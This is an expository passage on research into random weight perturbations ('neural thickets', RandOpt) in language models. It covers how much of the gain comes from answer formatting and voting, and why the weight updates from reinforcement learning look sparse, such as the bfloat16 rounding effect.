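In Qwen2.5 models with noise of size 0.001, the share of variants that did at least as well as the original (m = 0) rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

If noise changed a few answers at random, for better as often as for worse, about half of the variants would still match or beat the original. The rise to about 60% therefore shows mainly that noise harms large models less. The share of variants gaining at least 5% also rose steadily with model size, which is better evidence that improvements exist near the original weights.

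Gan and Isola also asked whether the good variants are specialists. They ranked 500 variants on each of the seven tasks and computed one minus the average correlation between the rankings. A result of 0 means the same variants are best at everything, and 1 means the rankings are unrelated. The measure rose with model size, which they interpret as growing specialization. But the rankings would also be unrelated if the variants differed mostly by luck. If variants really traded gains on one task for losses on another, the measure would rise above 1, up to a maximum of about 1.17 for seven tasks.

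RandOpt did not improve GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion parameters. On Countdown, RandOpt's gains became large only at about 1.5 billion parameters and above. RandOpt stayed near zero at every size when applied to models with random, untrained weights.

A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that random variants of a network become usefully diverse only after it has learned several kinds of curve. They trained a small network to continue curves, then tested 1,000 noisy variants on a straight line. Without pretraining, no variant came close. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the variants continued the line in many different ways, and some were right. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect and noise could not help.

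The failure on untrained models matters most for the golden ticket view. Large random networks do contain strong tickets, but a few thousand random guesses do not find anything comparable. Also, unlike tickets, RandOpt's candidates are complete models that use all their weights and differ only slightly from a model that pretraining had already made good. Gan and Isola draw a similar contrast with the lottery ticket hypothesis, noting that good starting points are rare among random weights, while good solutions become abundant around pretrained ones.

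### Answer format and voting

Some of RandOpt's gains come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Gan and Isola examined Qwen2.5 3B's GSM8K answers with a strict checker, which rejects a correct number in the wrong format. RandOpt fixed the format of 19.0% of the answers and corrected the mathematics in another 12.3%, while 0.7% became wrong. About three fifths of the improvement therefore came from formatting. Some of GRPO's gains also came from formatting.

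Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and then looked for the smallest change that would produce them. On Countdown with OLMo, adding noise to a single component of the first layer was enough to get at least 85% of the improvement.

Dufour and colleagues then tested variants that left all the weights unchanged. A language model gives every possible next token a score and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest. For each variant, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's score at every step and for every question. If "so" scores 2.0 and "therefore" 1.9, a variant that adds 0.3 to "therefore" will choose it instead, and the rest of its solution may then differ. They selected and combined these variants exactly as in RandOpt. They also tried voting without selection, using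 50 answers produced by the original model with ordinary random sampling.

| Model and task | Original model | RandOpt | Random token scores | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, USPTO | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 81.0% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
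| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |

Across 28 combinations of model and task, random token scores and RandOpt were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each was better in three. The USPTO score of 31.9% is exactly what a program would get by always naming the most common reaction class, so the label "expert" does not necessarily mean that a model can classify reactions.

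Voting alone accounts for most of the gain in the stronger models. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting on Countdown with OLMo, far below the 92.0% here, which made RandOpt stand out much more than it does in this comparison. In the weaker models, selection adds some further gain. It can help because a variant keeps the same noise from one question to the next, so its past score is evidence about its future answers. Ordinary sampling has no such persistent variants to select, since it draws new randomness each time.

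On 200 new Countdown questions, the variants that RandOpt had selected for OLMo were on average 69.7% accurate. Unselected variants scored 69.4%, and the original model 67.7%. The jump to about 92% came from combining them. Voting helps here, as averaging does in an ensemble, because the members make different mistakes. Dufour and colleagues prove that if the most common answer leads the next by a margin γ in probability, K independent variants return it with probability at least

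1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers. Suppose each variant answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the most common wrong answer comes up 20% of the time, and there are ten possible answers. A vote of 50 is then right with a probability of at least 98%.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, found the same pattern in their runs of RandOpt with 1,000 variants. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 3B scored 15.5%, its best-scoring variant 18.9%, and a vote of 20 variants 50.1%. On MATH-500, the best-scoring variant of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the original. When selection uses only 200 examples, the variant that scores highest on them often does so by luck.

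However, much better single variants can exist. Cendra and colleagues also used a search method that chooses each new variant based on earlier scores. One of its ten runs on Countdown found a variant of the 3-billion-parameter model with 34.5% accuracy, more than twice the original's, but they could not find the region around that variant again in later runs. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, likewise stresses that a high density of experts doesn't make them easy to find. In that audit, searches restricted to a few directions beat the unrestricted search in two tests and lost to it in two others.

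Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure around trained weights. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while the density measurements go up to 32 billion. But they found that a linear approximation, like the one that defines lazy training, correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes RandOpt's noise made to OLMo's choice of token, so most of the noise's effect was a small shift in one model's output scores. RandOpt is good evidence that voting among slightly different versions of a trained model works, but much weaker evidence that the versions have different abilities.

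### Small weight changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seemed to provide further evidence of selection. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. It left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had trained for more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

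The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights had changed, returned to the earlier model and trained only those. This model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% when they trained all the weights. The two models' weights also matched to within 0.0001, but this is a weak test because, at the learning rate they used, a weight would typically need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

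The rest of the trained model stayed in place, as it did with the random subsets of Adewuyi and colleagues, so this was not a winning ticket learning on its own. The success of those random subsets also suggests that it may matter little which weights are chosen.

Later work traced much of the apparent sparsity to rounding. Models usually run with weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. A change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in bfloat16. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which smaller changes add up. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004,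 and a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The weight must therefore move in the same direction for about 13 steps before its bfloat16 value changes.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test designed for bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged. This sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted weights as unchanged if they differed by up to 0.00001. They also reported that, under a much stricter threshold, the unchanged share in one PPO model falls from 81% to 52%.

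The visible changes are not randomly located, though. In two of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found similar overlap among five models trained from the same start on different data. The overlap disappeared when they rotated some of the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs, so it depends on how pretraining arranged the weights. Runs that change the same weights do not necessarily change them in the same way. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that, unlike supervised models, models trained with reinforcement learning do not converge on shared main directions.

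A small number of changed weights does not show that training selected an existing ability. Changing one weight in the XOR network made a hidden unit respond to a new input, and a large change to many weights could strengthen something the model already did. The training data is better evidence of whether the ability already existed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training also left about 90% of weights unchanged when the examples were correct answers that the model itself had produced. Reinforcement learning uses similar data, since it can reward only answers that the model already gives at least occasionally.

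The strongest hint of selection comes from an experiment by Morris and colleagues, which Gan and Isola cite, as do Cendra and colleagues. A Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers. Thirteen numbers can hold a few dozen bytes, far too little to describe how to solve word problems, so nearly all of that ability must have come from pretraining, which had adjusted billions of weights to predict text.
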